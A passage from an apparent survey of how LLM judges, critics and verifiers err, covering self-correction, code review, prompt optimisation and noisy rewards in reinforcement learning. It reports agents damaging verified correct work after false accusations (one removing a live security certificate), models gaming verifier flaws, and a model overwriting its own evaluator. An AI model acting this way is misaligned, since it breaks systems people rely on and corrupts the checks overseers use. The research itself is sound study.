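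The second figure makes GPT-4 look more lenient than it was. The loop stopped at the first approval, so a rejected plan was the final one only if the loop reached its round limit. With an average of 3.48 rounds per problem, GPT-4 must have rejected about 250 earlier plans, which are not in the count. If all of those were invalid, GPT-4 approved only about 13% of the invalid plans it saw. If some were valid, it made more false rejections than were counted.

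Even so, 41% of the plans GPT-4 approved did not work. Because the loop repeats until the judge approves a plan, each invalid plan is another chance for a wrong approval, and these errors accumulate among the final plans even when most individual verdicts are right. With the conventional checker as the judge, the same loop solved 88 of the 100 problems, compared with 55 when GPT-4 judged its own plans.

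Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, removed the loop and had a model write several answers to each question, then choose the best one. They compared the chosen answer with one picked at random from the same set. In 54 of 56 combinations of model and task, the model's choice was not significantly better than the random pick.

That result doesn't show that models are worse at judging their own work than that of others, but He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* They had people mark the errors in long stretches of reasoning by three models, then asked each model to find the errors in its own reasoning and in that of the other two. All three did worse on their own, and DeepSeek-R1's score was 36% lower. Differences in how subtle the models' mistakes were can't fully explain this, because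 the model with the most obvious mistakes should then have scored higher on its own work. The score combines missed errors with false alarms, so it doesn't show which kind increased.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They compared how models judged their own answers, those of other models in the same family (such as a larger version), and those of models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted a larger share of the wrong answers that came from themselves or their family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

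To measure how useful a judge is, Lu and colleagues define its gain:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

If a solver is right 60% of the time, and 80% of the answers its judge accepts are right, the gain is 20 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when the judge and solver came from different model families. As the judge's own solutions became more similar in content to the solver's, gains shrank and the judge accepted wrong answers more often. This suggests that a judge tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself.

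In the two model families where Lu and colleagues could compare versions before and after training to reason at length, the trained versions accepted their own wrong answers more often and gained even less from judging their own work. One likely reason is that such models already check their work while solving, so the mistakes left in the final answer are ones they have already missed once. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the outputs of Qwen3 models and 73% of those of DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

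The advantage of judging across families may partly reflect the strength of the solvers. When a strong model judges other families instead of itself, many of the answers come from weaker solvers, whose mistakes could be easier to spot.

### Why a single accuracy figure misleads

Judges tend to accept more wrong solutions when the solver is stronger. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without reference answers. On mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B, under the same instructions. Nearly all the judges showed this pattern, in mathematics and in two other subjects.

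Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes solvers make. Weak solvers often contradict themselves or make other visible errors, while a strong solver may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the solution reads well but reaches a wrong answer. A separate model that searched the solutions for surface errors found fewer as the solvers got stronger.

A judge that accepts many wrong answers can be almost useless as a filter. Suppose two solvers are each right half of the time, and a judge accepts 95% of their correct answers. If the judge also accepts 32% of the first solver's wrong answers, about 75% of that solver's accepted answers are correct. If it accepts 83% of the second solver's wrong answers, only about 53% of that solver's accepted answers are correct, compared with 50% without a judge.

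Using a larger judge does not reliably solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage as a judge over the small Qwen2.5-7B shrank as the solvers grew stronger.

False rejections depended instead on how hard the problem was. Gupta and Joshi report that judges in the same study rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, but 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results. On a hard problem the judge's own solution is often wrong, so a correct answer looks like a mistake. In the hardest quarter, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a visible error of this kind. The share of wrong answers that judges caught had no consistent relation to difficulty.

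Rule-based checkers, which compare answers with a key, make the opposite error. Huang and colleagues found that they rejected more correct answers as solvers became stronger, because strong solvers can handle problems whose answers take complicated forms. This error may therefore become more common as a model improves in training, and a language model judging without a key may also accept more wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi caution that researchers have not yet directly measured whether such judges accept more wrong answers during reinforcement learning.

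An overall accuracy figure shows none of this, and it also depends on the mix of answers in the test. A judge with the MATH-500 model judge's error rates would be 82% accurate on a set where 90% of the answers are correct. A judge that approved everything would be 90% accurate on that set, but it would catch no wrong answers.

How well a judge performs in a large search depends on how its two error rates trade off across all passing thresholds, so knowing both rates at one threshold is not enough to predict it. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner and colleagues, 2026) shows this for methods that draw many answers and use a judge to pick one. In general, performance with many samples cannot be predicted from performance with few.

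### Why the same model can be harsh on code and lenient on answers

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, not on whether it is a program or a model. For model judges, the evidence suggests that the direction depends on the request, the reference and the work's author. Code review and answer grading usually differ in all three, so nobody can yet say how much each contributes.

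When a judge reports something that isn't there, the effect depends on what it was asked to find. A code reviewer looks for defects, so imagining one can lead it to reject correct code. A rubric judge looks for things the response should contain, and may accept a response because it imagines a missing statement is there. The reviewers that invented requirements for correct hardware modules and the rubric judges that credited unstated doses may thus share the same weakness. Wording alone can also shift the balance between false rejections and false acceptances, as it did when Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o for repairs as well as verdicts.

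A complete reference answer makes a judge more likely to reject a response, because every difference from the reference can look like a fault. This happens with string-matching programs and with models, such as the judge in *Beyond Case Law* that marked legal answers against official ones. A rubric instead lists things to find and doesn't restrict the rest of the response. Without a reference, a judge has to rely on its own solution. If that solution is wrong, the judge may reject a correct answer, and it will probably accept a wrong answer that contains the same mistake.

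This also helps explain why some subjects are easier to judge than others. A judge can check a completed Sudoku against the rules without solving it, but checking a historical date requires the correct date, and a model that learned the wrong one will approve the same error. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on logical and mathematical problems than on questions of factual knowledge.

Which model wrote an answer mainly affects how often a judge accepts wrong work. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, wrong answers from stronger models were much harder to catch, while correct ones were only slightly easier to recognise. Similarity between the judge and the model that wrote the answer has a comparable effect, which is greatest when they are the same model. A judge that seems strict when tested on an old model's answers may therefore be lenient on those of a stronger successor from the same family.

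## What a wrong critique does to the text being revised

When a model rewrites a draft after a critique, it may correct a wrong draft or introduce an error into a correct one. Whether revision helps overall depends on how often each happens and on how many drafts were correct to begin with.

### Breakages and repairs

Suppose that a share *p* of a model's answers are right. In each round of revision, the model breaks a share *a* of the right answers and repairs a share *b* of the wrong ones. The new share of right answers is

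*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

If 80 of 100 answers start out right (*p* = 0.80), and one round of revision breaks 10% of the right answers (*a* = 0.10) and repairs 20% of the wrong ones (*b* = 0.20), then it breaks 8 answers and repairs 4, so accuracy falls to 0.76. This happens even though the repair rate is twice the break rate, because there are four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

If the rounds continue with the same *a* and *b*, accuracy keeps falling until breakages and repairs balance, which happens at

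*b* / (*a* + *b*)

In the example, accuracy settles at 0.67. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that value by 1 − *a* − *b* = 0.7, so accuracy goes from 0.80 to 0.76, 0.73, 0.71 and so on. The starting accuracy doesn't affect where it settles, so with the same critic a model that started at 0.50 would climb to 0.67. A critic helps a model that is right 80% of the time only if the share of wrong answers it repairs is more than four times the share of right answers it breaks. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the ratio has to be more than 19.

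If the model rewrites only the answers that the critic rejects, the breakage share *a* is the critic's false-rejection rate times the share of wrongly rejected answers that the reviser damages. Likewise, the repair share *b* is the share of wrong answers that the critic catches times the share of those that the reviser fixes. If the critic never rejected a correct answer, *a* would be zero, and accuracy would climb towards 100% as long as *b* was above zero.

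Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, published this model with different symbols and tested it. They estimated the two shares from a single round of self-correction and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, for eight models and eight sets of questions. The predicted curves closely matched the measured ones. For the small model Llama 3 8B, they also chose the initial answers so that accuracy started at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, and all six runs converged on the same value. Yang and colleagues call this value an upper bound, which is accurate for runs that start below it, but the runs that started at 100% fell to it.

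The fit covers older models, such as GPT-4 Turbo, and a simple kind of revision in which the model saw the question and its last answer but no written critique. It also depends on *a* and *b* staying the same from round to round. They stayed nearly constant for Llama 3 8B, but they may not elsewhere. If some mistakes are easy to repair and others almost impossible, the early rounds repair the easy ones and *b* falls.

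### Models revising their own answers

Early studies disagreed about whether models could improve their own answers. *Self-Refine* (2023) reported improvements when a model commented on its own output and then rewrote it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Jie Huang and colleagues, reported that same year that self-correction without outside information, such as test results, could turn right answers into wrong ones. Gladys Tyen and colleagues found that models struggled to locate mistakes in reasoning but could often correct a mistake once someone pointed to it. This suggests that *b* was low because models had trouble finding the mistakes.

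*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures critiques by the corrections they produce. A model reads a question and a solution, writes a critique and then a corrected solution, and scores a point if the corrected answer is right. The questions come from five mathematics collections and three multiple-choice ones. An older test, CriticBench, counted a critique as good if its verdict on the answer was correct, but people who read a sample of these critiques judged about a third of the ones with correct verdicts to be of low quality.

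Five of the six models became less accurate when they critiqued their own solutions.

| Model | First answer right | Right after self-critique | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | −5.1 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | −4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | −4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | −2.9 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | −1.8 |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | +3.3 |

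Self-critique improved the overall score of o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length, but the gain came mostly from two collections on which its first answers were surprisingly poor. On College Math, it got 20.1% right at first, when every other model got at least 40%, and 44.1% after self-critique. Its low first score may have been due to something other than weak reasoning, such as the format of the answers. On the other six collections, it lost 2.9 points on average. These results make it less certain that o1-mini has a real ability to correct itself, as Tang and colleagues conclude.

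The models did better at correcting solutions by other models. Half of those solutions were right, and the six models raised that share to between 55.1% and 65.6%. But when half the solutions are right, a critic only has to fix a larger share of the wrong ones than it breaks of the right ones to raise accuracy. Critics that fixed and broke the same shares could easily lower the accuracy of a writer that was right 90% of the time, because there would be nine right solutions to break for every wrong one to fix.

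### Reviewers that rewrite code

The same calculation applies to newer models. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 recent competition problems and then review each other's drafts and their own. The reviewer could not run any code and had to return a final program, which could be the unchanged draft. Hidden tests then checked both the draft and the final program.

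| Writer | Reviewer | Passing drafts broken | Failing drafts repaired | Accuracy before and after | *b*/(*a* + *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 of 83 | 26 of 33 | 71.6% → 89.7% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 6 of 83 | 21 of 33 | 71.6% → 84.5% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 106 | 3 of 10 | 91.4% → 91.4% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 13 of 106 | 3 of 10 | 91.4% → 82.8% | 71% |

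GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts but made Claude's worse overall. In both cases, it repaired a larger share of the faulty programs than it broke of the working ones. But Claude's drafts included 106 working programs and only ten faulty ones, and GPT-5.5 repaired a much smaller share of those ten than of its own faulty programs. The values in the last column are rough because they extrapolate from one round, and those for Claude's drafts also depend on just ten failures.

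The two shares therefore depend on both the writer and the reviewer, and can't be applied to a different writer. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude, which spent more than twice as long on each draft, had already caught most of the mistakes that a reader could find. They also noticed, without counting cases, that as a reviewer Claude tended to keep a draft's structure and repair one detail, while GPT-5.5 tended to start over when unsure. On one problem, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding the median of a moving window of numbers with one that failed. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it included no instruction to decide first whether the draft needed changing.

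In Farrag's replication of the code-review experiment, reviewers that rejected a program also had to supply a corrected version, which Farrag then ran. Of 406 edits to programs labelled correct, 335 still passed the tests, 50 failed them and 21 did not run, so 17.5% did damage. Some of the programs labelled correct turned out to be faulty. Excluding those programs, 35 of 121 edits did damage, or 28.9%, with a 95% interval from 14% to 44%. So most unfounded objections led to an edit that passed the tests, although some of the test suites were too small to catch every new fault.

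Combined with the 5.9% false-rejection rate from the settled labels, this gives an *a* of about 1.7%. The reviewers rejected over 99% of the buggy programs, and 93.1% of their edits to those passed, so *b* is about 92%. If 10 of 100 programs were buggy, applying every edit would break one or two of the correct programs and repair about nine of the buggy ones. This is far better than GPT-5.5's result with Claude's drafts. One likely reason is that Farrag's buggy programs were mostly short, with a small planted defect that the reviewers nearly always located, whereas the mistakes in Claude's drafts remained after a strong model had reasoned at length.

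### Agents told that correct work is faulty

The damage from a false rejection depends on how readily the reviser believes it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 365 tasks for AI agents, models that can edit files and run commands. In each task, the work first reached a state that the researchers had verified as correct. The agent then saw a false claim, in a message or a file, that the finished work had caused some later problem. The claim did not name a remedy. The agent had records that supported the existing work, but it could not reach the systems that held the facts needed to settle the matter. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

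In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's approved security certificate for an error and asked the agent to fix the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that no replacement was available and that removing the current certificate would disable secure connections. It removed the certificate anyway, which took the site's secure service offline.

Across 14 models, agents damaged correct work in between 12.5% of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) and 60.1% (MiniMax M2.7). The rate was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Weaker models mostly accepted the false accusation and acted on it. Stronger models more often cited the evidence for keeping the work and then changed it anyway, so better recognition of a false accusation is not enough to protect the work. This pattern accounts for more than half of Opus 5's damaging runs.

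These percentages estimate the second factor in *a*, the share of wrongly rejected work that the reviser damages. At these rates, if a critic wrongly rejected 10% of an agent's good work, the reviser would damage between 1% and 6% of all the good work. The percentages may be too high for ordinary critiques. Another model, Claude Fable 5, wrote the accusations to a design by the researchers that made them impossible for the agent to check and often added pressure, such as urgency or a superior's authority. A critique of a short program is easier to check against the program.

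The agent program around the model also changed the result. Grok 4.5 damaged work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode. Instructions made a larger difference. When Mao and colleagues required GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3 to have new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work, the share of damaging runs fell from 41.9% to 13.2%, although the accusations were the same.

### Prompts revised by critique

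A model can also critique and revise a prompt, the standing instructions another model follows for a task. In one family of methods, a model tries some training questions with the current prompt. A second call describes how the answers should change, a third describes how the prompt should change to produce those answers, and a fourth rewrites the prompt. Developers call the feedback a "textual gradient", after the quantity used in ordinary training to adjust a network's numbers. If the comparison held, feedback based on wrong information should move the prompt in a wrong direction.

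Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether wrong feedback harms the revised prompt by giving the feedback step deliberately wrong answers to the training questions. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operations. For each type of question, they compared prompts built on right and wrong answers four times. None of the twelve comparisons showed a significant loss of accuracy from the wrong answers.

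This is weaker evidence of harmlessness than it sounds. Half of the comparisons used a simple procedure that always adopted the new prompt, with 30 runs per condition. If wrong answers had lowered accuracy by 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect, each of these tests would have had a 79% chance of detecting it. The other half used a procedure that scored several prompts and kept the best, with only five runs per condition and a 12% chance of detecting the same effect. A moderate loss could easily have gone unnoticed. However, after 100 rounds of feedback based on the same wrong answers, the model had still not learned to give those answers, which is further evidence against the comparison with gradients.

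Leaving the answers out did hurt performance on the liar puzzles under the simple procedure. Melcer and colleagues think the rewritten prompts mostly contain general advice, such as reasoning step by step or avoiding the conclusion "unknown", and little about any particular question. On that account, even a wrong answer may be useful if it shows that the puzzle calls for a definite one.

One of their most successful prompts came from a false critique. A model had answered "unknown" for all three characters in a puzzle, and the critic objected that all three were telling the truth, although one character's status could not be determined. The critic also claimed that such puzzles always have definite answers, and the next prompt told the model never to settle for "unknown". Accuracy rose because the model had been giving up too often and "unknown" was rarely right. Feedback based on the true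 answers usually produced milder advice, which the model followed less consistently. Telling the model never to answer "unknown" would have lowered accuracy on puzzles where that answer was often right.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STEVE*, report a case where the feedback did harm. Their starting prompt gave 74.1% accuracy. Feedback on a question that the model had got wrong produced a prompt with 88.9% accuracy, while feedback on a question it had got right produced one with 38.5%. When the answer is already correct, the critic has no failure to explain, but the procedure still requires it to come up with an improvement.

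That example is extreme. In a fuller test, Xu and colleagues ran the optimisation using only questions the model already answered correctly.

| Feedback from | School mathematics | Yes-or-no reasoning | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 76.3% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct cases only | 76.5% | 86.8% | 76.1% |
| All cases | 82.5% | 90.1% | 87.1% |
| Failed cases only | 84.1% | 91.5% | 92.2% |

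Feedback on correct cases lowered accuracy by about two points on two tasks and left the third unchanged. Feedback on failures worked better, but even accurate criticisms could add up to a bad prompt. In one run, repeated feedback on failures first raised accuracy to 88.9%. After 12 steps, the prompt had grown past 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and was full of rules for special cases, and accuracy had fallen to 73.2%.

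The two sets of results are hard to fully reconcile. A wrong reference answer makes a correct response look like a failure, so Melcer and colleagues' critics must also have criticized correct responses, yet this did no measurable harm. Some of the difference may come from the model that followed the prompts. Xu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow them in their main experiments, and a stronger model may be better at ignoring bad advice in its prompt.

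### Critiques as a reason to try again

A critique can also improve an answer without containing any useful information, if it causes the reviser to make a new attempt. Suppose a reviser ignores everything a critic writes, but answers the question afresh whenever the critic rejects the old answer. Each attempt is right with probability *p*, independently of the one before. If *r* is the false-rejection rate and *f* the false-acceptance rate, then

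*a* = *r*(1 − *p*) and *b* = (1 − *f*)*p*

so one round changes accuracy by

(1 − *p*)*b* − *pa* = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *f* − *r*) = *p*(1 − *p*)*J*

With *p* = 0.80 and a critic whose verdicts are right 70% of the time, *J* is 0.4 and accuracy rises by 6.4 points, even if every explanation the critic gives is false. The verdicts produce this gain because they send a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones back for another attempt. A critic that rejected every answer would have a *J* of zero and, on average, would leave accuracy unchanged.

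Real gains from this source should be smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If it always got the same 80% of questions right and the same 20% wrong, new attempts wouldn't fix any errors, and only information about the mistakes could help.

Several results fit this explanation. Yang and colleagues' models often improved when just given the question again. In *Constitutional AI*, large models revised harmful answers about as well without critiques as with them. Melcer and colleagues found that a request to improve the prompt, with no examples or feedback, raised accuracy on the science questions and the arithmetic. On the arithmetic, though, feedback based on examples raised accuracy further, so there the feedback added something beyond a new attempt.

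Revising a draft can also be worse than starting again. In RealCritic, four of the six models got fewer questions right when they corrected another model's solutions than when they answered the same questions from scratch. For example, half of the solutions GPT-4o received were right. Its corrections raised that share to 55.1%, but it scored 58.6% when it answered from scratch.

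## What wrong rewards do in reinforcement learning

A wrong reward changes the model that writes all later answers, whereas a wrong critique damages at most the draft it concerns. Training combines many thousands of rewards, so random errors can cancel, but the model can also learn to produce whatever the verifier wrongly accepts.

### Learning by comparison within a group

Most studies of wrong rewards use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers in a group are right and the verifier makes no mistakes, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

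GRPO cannot teach a model to solve a problem that it never gets right, because every attempt then gets the same reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rate or Fate?* that learning is fastest on questions the model gets right about half the time.

Two common additions affect how much harm errors do. Clipping limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty discourages drift from the model's original behaviour.

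### How random errors shrink the signal

Suppose a verifier makes only random errors, with a false-acceptance rate *f* and a false-rejection rate *r*. A right answer earns 1 unless the verifier rejects it, so its average reward is 1 − *r*. A wrong answer earns 1 only if the verifier accepts it, so its average reward is *f*. The gap between them is

(1 − *r*) − *f* = 1 − *f* − *r* = *J*

This is the same *J* that shows whether repeated verdicts can separate good work from bad. Subtracting the group mean lowers both averages by the same amount, so the gap between them is still *J*. Dividing by the standard deviation *σ* then makes the gap in advantage *J*/*σ*.

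The next table compares a perfect verifier with the two checkers that Cai and colleagues tested on MATH-500. The last two rows show what the formula gives for large groups if the errors are random.

| | Perfect verifier | Rule-based checker | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward for a right answer | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Average reward for a wrong answer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| *J* | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
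| Advantage gap when 50% of answers are right | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Advantage gap when 95% of answers are right | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

Errors weaken the training signal most when the model being trained is already good. With a perfect verifier, a rare wrong answer gets a large negative advantage because most of its group is right. With the model judge, about four in five rejected answers would be right. Rad and colleagues derive that, late in training, the share of wrong answers falls with the inverse square of the number of steps if there are no false rejections, so cutting it tenfold takes about three times as many steps. With false rejections, it takes ten times as many.

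The sign of *J* determines the direction of learning. When *J* is positive, right answers receive higher rewards on average than wrong ones and become more common. When it is zero, the updates have no consistent direction and the model drifts. When it is negative, wrong answers receive higher rewards on average and training makes the model worse.

Rad and colleagues tested the effect of wrong rewards by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to write Python programs. They randomly flipped the verdicts on individual answers and trained the model five times at each setting, for 1,410 steps each time. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

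| *J* | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results of the two settings with a *J* of 0.3 differ because the model started with few right answers. Of 1,000 early answers, about 128 would be right. The verifier that makes only false rejections would reward 38 answers, all of them right. The one that makes only false acceptances would reward about 738, of which 610 are wrong. Rad and colleagues connect the result to their formula for late training, but under that formula the verifier that makes only false acceptances should do better, and here it did worse. False acceptances may therefore do more harm early in training and false rejections more at the end.

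### Slower learning or a lower ceiling

In the simplest version of the theory, any positive *J* eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate" and estimate that a *J* of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. Their experiments were too short to show where accuracy would end up.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests the prediction on school-level word problems, using models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Using more computing power for larger groups of answers did not close the accuracy gap caused by false acceptances and false rejections. This doesn't rule out closing the gap with much longer training, which is another way to use more computing power.

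With a KL penalty, reward errors lower the accuracy a model can reach, even in theory. Training settles where the pull of the rewards balances the penalty's pull back towards the original model, and a smaller *J* weakens only the pull of the rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* gives a formula for the balance point. For a model that starts at 20% accuracy, with a penalty weight of 1, accuracy settles at about 68% with a perfect verifier and 41% with the MATH-500 judge's error rates. With a weight of 0.1, the formula puts both above 99%, so the loss from reward errors depends heavily on the penalty weight.

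In Gupta and Joshi's experiments, randomly flipping rewards lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points. Training ran for a fixed time with a KL penalty and no clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the training settings caused part of the drop.

### How much random error models tolerate

The most quoted evidence that training can tolerate wrong rewards comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems after choosing a random share of the questions and reversing the reward for every answer to them. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85% with correct rewards, and reached 72.02% when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. Training failed when the share was 50%, where *J* is zero.

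Wrong rewards harmed Llama-3.1-8B far more. Its accuracy fell to zero when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions, although *J* was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. They attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning, since it also did much worse than Qwen with correct rewards. Unstable training may be another cause. When Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the same Llama model on programming tasks, its score peaked at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505 even with correct rewards.

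Plesner and colleagues mainly studied Qwen3 8B on short Python tasks, scoring programs by the share of tests they passed. Reversing all the results for up to 20% of groups lowered the average score by less than one percentage point. Reversing 30% lowered it by about two points, and the loss was substantial at 40%. These estimates are rough, since the evaluation used only 90 problems and the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

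They also compared ways of distributing the same 10% of errors:

| What each flip reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's result for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test's result for one answer | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors confined to single answers did more harm than errors shared by the whole group. Reversing a whole group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability *p*, the expected advantage is

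(1 − *p*) × *A* + *p* × (−*A*) = (1 − 2*p*) × *A*

which still has the right sign whenever *p* is below 0.5. An error on one answer also distorts the comparison with the others. If all eight answers are right and the verifier rejects one, that answer gets an advantage of about −2.6 and the rest get +0.4, although there was nothing to learn. Reversing the whole group would have left eight equal rewards and no update.

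Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, that flips on single answers would only make rewards sparser and hardly affect the final result. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that compares rewards with a learned prediction instead of a group mean, so each view may hold for its own method. Plesner and colleagues also made most of their comparisons with only one or two training runs per setting.

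Some models improve even when the rewards contain no information about correctness. Gupta and Joshi report that Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on a newer competition. One explanation is that clipping amplifies Qwen's existing tendency to reason in code. Another is that its training data included the test problems, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of them from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. A third is that strong models gain from almost any training of this kind.

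Lv and colleagues got a similar result by rewarding phrases such as "first, I need to" without checking the answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21% before the model began reasoning for so long that it ran out of space to answer. A Qwen model's high score on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence that it learned from noisy verdicts. Of the 46 studies Gupta and Joshi count that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

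The tolerance was also smaller outside mathematics. Lv and colleagues trained three reward models for open-ended requests, with accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65%, and used each to train a language model. Responses from the language model trained with the 85% reward model beat those from the 75% version by a net margin of only 4 percentage points, but beat those from the 65% version by 25 points. The least accurate reward model's scores also varied less, so error rates may explain only part of its disadvantage.

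### Errors that a model learns to exploit

Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of errors that depend on the content of an answer. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the right answer, and planted a different error in the verifier for each run.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
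| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common typesetting code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models started at 20.6% and 16.2%. Random errors and the typesetting error mostly delayed learning. However, when the verifier randomly rejected half of the right answers, OLMo ended well below the score it reached without verifier errors.

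Accepting near misses caused a plateau. The models soon learned to write answers that were close enough to be accepted, and by about step 50 the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost all rewards were then 1, leaving almost no differences in reward to learn from. As the false-acceptance rate rose towards 1 during training, *J* fell towards zero. A *J* measured before training would not have shown this fall.

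Rewarding "Certainly" and rewarding "python" had different effects because the words came with different behaviour. A model can open with "Certainly!" and still do the sum correctly. To include "python", the models wrote something that looked like code and then made up its output, so rewarding the word also rewarded invented results, and accuracy collapsed.

To predict these outcomes, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage, computed with correct rewards, of responses that contain the trigger. They trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear before the model could exploit them.

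The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the initial responses and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model learned to repeat its instructions, which contained the phrase, and its final accuracy was 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. The model stopped using it and reached 89% accuracy.

A verifier that makes fewer errors can do more harm. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it initially approved fewer wrong answers than when it accepted them on both sides. But the training results were worse, especially for OLMo, probably because every false acceptance pushed the model's answers in the same direction.

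The models exploited the error less when it was less reliable. When the verifier accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, the models no longer collapsed completely, and when it accepted them 50% of the time, they stopped exploiting the word. At that rate, a wrong answer with the word earned 0.5 on average, while a right answer still earned 1.

Collapse also happens with real judges. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a judge that tended to approve generic openings, and 94% of the model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". Li, Wu and Liu found that five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. Retraining the judge on known triggers prevented these collapses, but a new search found other triggers that the retrained judge accepted up to 31% of the time.

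A model with access to its own evaluator can exploit it more directly. In experiments by Wu and Tang, which Gupta and Joshi also cover, a small model learned to overwrite the evaluator in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the programming problems.

Whether a false acceptance is exploitable depends on the model as well as the judge. A Qwen model that had already been instruction-trained never wrote "python" while solving Egashira and colleagues' sums, so the planted error had no effect on it. The incomplete programming tests studied in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* did not lead to collapse either. Gupta and Joshi found that these tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed the held-out score by only 0.20, and that false acceptances did not become more common over 800 steps. The errors seem to have been too specific to particular tasks for the model to learn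 a general way to exploit them.

### Answer keys that repeat the model's mistakes

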